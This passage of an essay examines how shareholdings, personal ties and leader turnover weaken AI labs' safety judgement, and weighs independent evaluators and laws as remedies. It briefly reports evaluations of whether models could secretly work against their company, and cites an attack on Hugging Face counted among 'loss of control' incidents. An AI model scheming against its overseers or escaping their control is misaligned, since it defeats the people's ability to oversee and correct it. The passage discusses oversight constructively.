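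*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. Participants based their choices partly on whether their opponent had just played safe, which suggests that one player's caution can encourage another's. However, participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If lab leaders behave similarly, a careful lab will have the least influence on rivals that are behind, and will find it hardest to stay careful if it falls behind itself. Lab leaders know far more about AI than most experiment participants, but they also have far more to lose by coming second.

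*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country or company that races makes its opponents more likely to race. It concludes that racing may not be in anyone's interest, even from a selfish point of view. That seems right about rivals who would slow down if they felt safe doing so. It doesn't help with developers who would go ahead whatever anyone else did, and at least a few have said they would.

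### What shares do to a leader's judgement

If Amodei halted a model and Anthropic's share price fell by 10%, he would lose about $2 billion on paper. He might accept that loss to prevent a catastrophe he could see coming. The decision would be harder if three engineers found a test result alarming and three others considered it a fluke, because he could then choose the reassuring interpretation without deciding to put money first.

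Owning shares can also compromise an investor who has no say in the lab. After Wei Dai explained why he had turned down Anthropic's first funding round, someone suggested that he could have invested and criticised the company anyway. Another participant thought this unrealistic, arguing that companies usually expect their investors not to attack them and would leave a critic out of later rounds. An investor who lobbied for strict rules would be working against her own financial interest, while people close to the company tried to win her over.

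Jaan Tallinn is a partial counterexample, because he invested in Anthropic and has still called for a cap on computing power that would restrain it. But he was already rich when he invested, and it would be a mistake to expect the same independence from someone whose wealth is mostly shares in one lab.

### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy since 2019. In late 2025 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should think and behave. He saw at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future, and wrote that Anthropic itself might cause human extinction or play an important part in it. He also thought that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

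He was joining Anthropic because he thought the company probably did more good than harm, and that the job suited his skills. A reader asked why he felt comfortable accepting shares. The reader pointed out that someone who evaluates an AI's character might conclude that it is unsafe to train or release the model any further, and should not lose a fortune by saying so.

An Anthropic employee replied that shares had hardly any effect in practice. The employee had argued inside the company for commercially costly measures and could not remember ever thinking about the share price while doing so. Another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed but thought colleagues' opinions and the comfort of a secure, prestigious job were much stronger sources of bias. This is plausible, but it is not much of a reason to add a financial source of bias.

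Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and thought it was worst for a lab's leaders, who own the most shares and make the most important decisions. Even a perfectly clear-headed shareholder might want something other than what was best for the world. But he also cared about what the money could do for his family, his independence and the causes he supports. He decided to accept the shares for now and to reconsider once he knew the job better.

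Giving shares away would remove less of the conflict than one might expect. According to an Anthropic employee, the company matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their shares. Someone who pledged half of $10 million in shares could therefore direct $20 million to charity. If the match is also in shares, a safety decision that cut the price by 10% would cost those charities $2 million. A generous person might find that harder to accept than a personal loss.

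Owning shares may even help an employee persuade colleagues, because when she argues for an expensive delay, she can say that it will cost her as much as anyone else. That is a reasonable argument for people whose main job is persuasion to own shares, but not for those who have to judge whether a model is safe.

The simplest remedy would be to pay safety evaluators as much in total as their colleagues, but entirely in cash. Carlsmith noted that if they had to give up their shares without compensation, safety jobs would become less attractive than jobs making models more capable. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that outside evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating". The same reasoning applies to employees who evaluate its models, and most strongly to the executives who decide what to do about the results.

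### Friends, relatives and disclosure

Outsiders can use the price of shares to estimate how much they might matter, but personal ties are harder to assess. In 2017, Open Philanthropy disclosed Holden Karnofsky's relationship with the Amodeis. He later went to work at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president and her brother, Dario, is chief executive. Nothing suggests that he keeps quiet about safety problems. But most people would find it easier to accuse a stranger of recklessness than a brother-in-law, even when the relationship has been disclosed.

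Friends and directors also depend on what a leader tells them. OpenAI's directors, for example, heard about a skipped safety review from an employee, not from Sam Altman. Employees may become less willing to pass on this kind of information if they think it could cost them their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account, and outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

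An honest leader can mislead people by being wrong. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research and development section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic based part of its case on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions made it weak evidence about the overall risk. A friend who asked Amodei over dinner whether things were under control might have got a sincere answer based on that survey.

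### When the leader changes

Influence that depends on a friendship can end with a single argument, and people are most likely to quarrel when they disagree, which is also when they need influence most. Elon Musk lost his access to Larry Page after they fell out over AI, and he lost his say in OpenAI after he fell out with its other founders.

Leaders also retire, lose power struggles or change their minds, as Demis Hassabis did about military uses of AI. If there is a 10% chance each year that one of these things ends a leader's commitment to caution, the commitment has a 59% chance of lasting five years and a 35% chance of lasting ten. The 10% figure is only a guess, but many boards replace their chief executives at least that often. A funder who spends years earning one leader's trust may have to start again with a successor.

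Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could keep choosing most of the board after the founders leave. But trustees can be replaced too, and they may be less worried than the founders were.

### Why goodwill still matters

Legislators cannot write a rule for every danger in advance. No rule required Anthropic to withhold its Mythos model from general release. A regulator might have reached the same decision eventually, but the company already had the model and knew what it could do. A less careful leader could have released it and waited for somebody to object.

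Outsiders may struggle to understand a problem even after a lab lets them in. The researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had only six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later admitted that they lacked good ways to understand what large groups of agents were doing.

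Some decisions also depend on political judgement. Karnofsky, speaking for himself, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that he could not name a level of capability at which he would stop if he ran a lab. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he were unsure what it wanted, he would ask what stopping could achieve. If he announced that he was stopping, governments and other labs might take it seriously or might laugh and carry on, and he would have to judge which was more likely because no statute could settle it.

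However, a lab that keeps its thresholds this flexible can always find a reason to continue. Carlsmith himself was wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at crippling cost to its business. Goodwill is most useful for noticing new dangers and acting quickly on them. Law is better when caution is very expensive, because it also binds competitors who would otherwise profit from a lab's caution. It applies even if a leader doesn't care about safety, and remains in force after a careful leader has left.

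### Making caution less dependent on character

Independent evaluators can help only if the lab doesn't control what they see and say. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree.

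Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is a good example. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which gives the company some reason to cooperate.

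Evaluators also need to be able to criticise a lab without losing business or access. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to work as one of its embedded evaluators, although the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab. They are right, since a harsh report could cost Accenture much more than its fee for writing it. METR takes no payment from labs, but a lab could still decline to invite it back. A law that required audits and let someone other than the lab choose the auditor would deal with both problems.

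Some safety duties are already law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Californian, New York and European laws make it harder for a lab to hide a danger, but they don't set a common limit on how fast labs may advance.

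Governments can also sue. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as saying that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI will have to answer those allegations whether or not Altman is worried about extinction. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, which would be too late if the harm were extinction.

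The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Its signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and ITPro reports that OpenAI presented its four agreements as part of keeping that promise. Labs also give embedded evaluators access voluntarily, except where their contracts require it. A signatory that changed its mind would risk embarrassment, but no court could make it comply with the accord.

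An agreement with penalties could change rivals' incentives. In the two-team race, each team has an expected value of 0.5 if both maintain total safety, but either could raise its own to 0.54 by secretly dropping to 82% safety. A penalty worth 5% of a successful project would remove that temptation if the cheat were certain to be caught. The penalty would have to be about 9% if inspectors caught only half of all cheats, and about 44% if they caught one in ten. The more cheating embedded evaluators can detect, the smaller the penalty needed to sustain an agreement.
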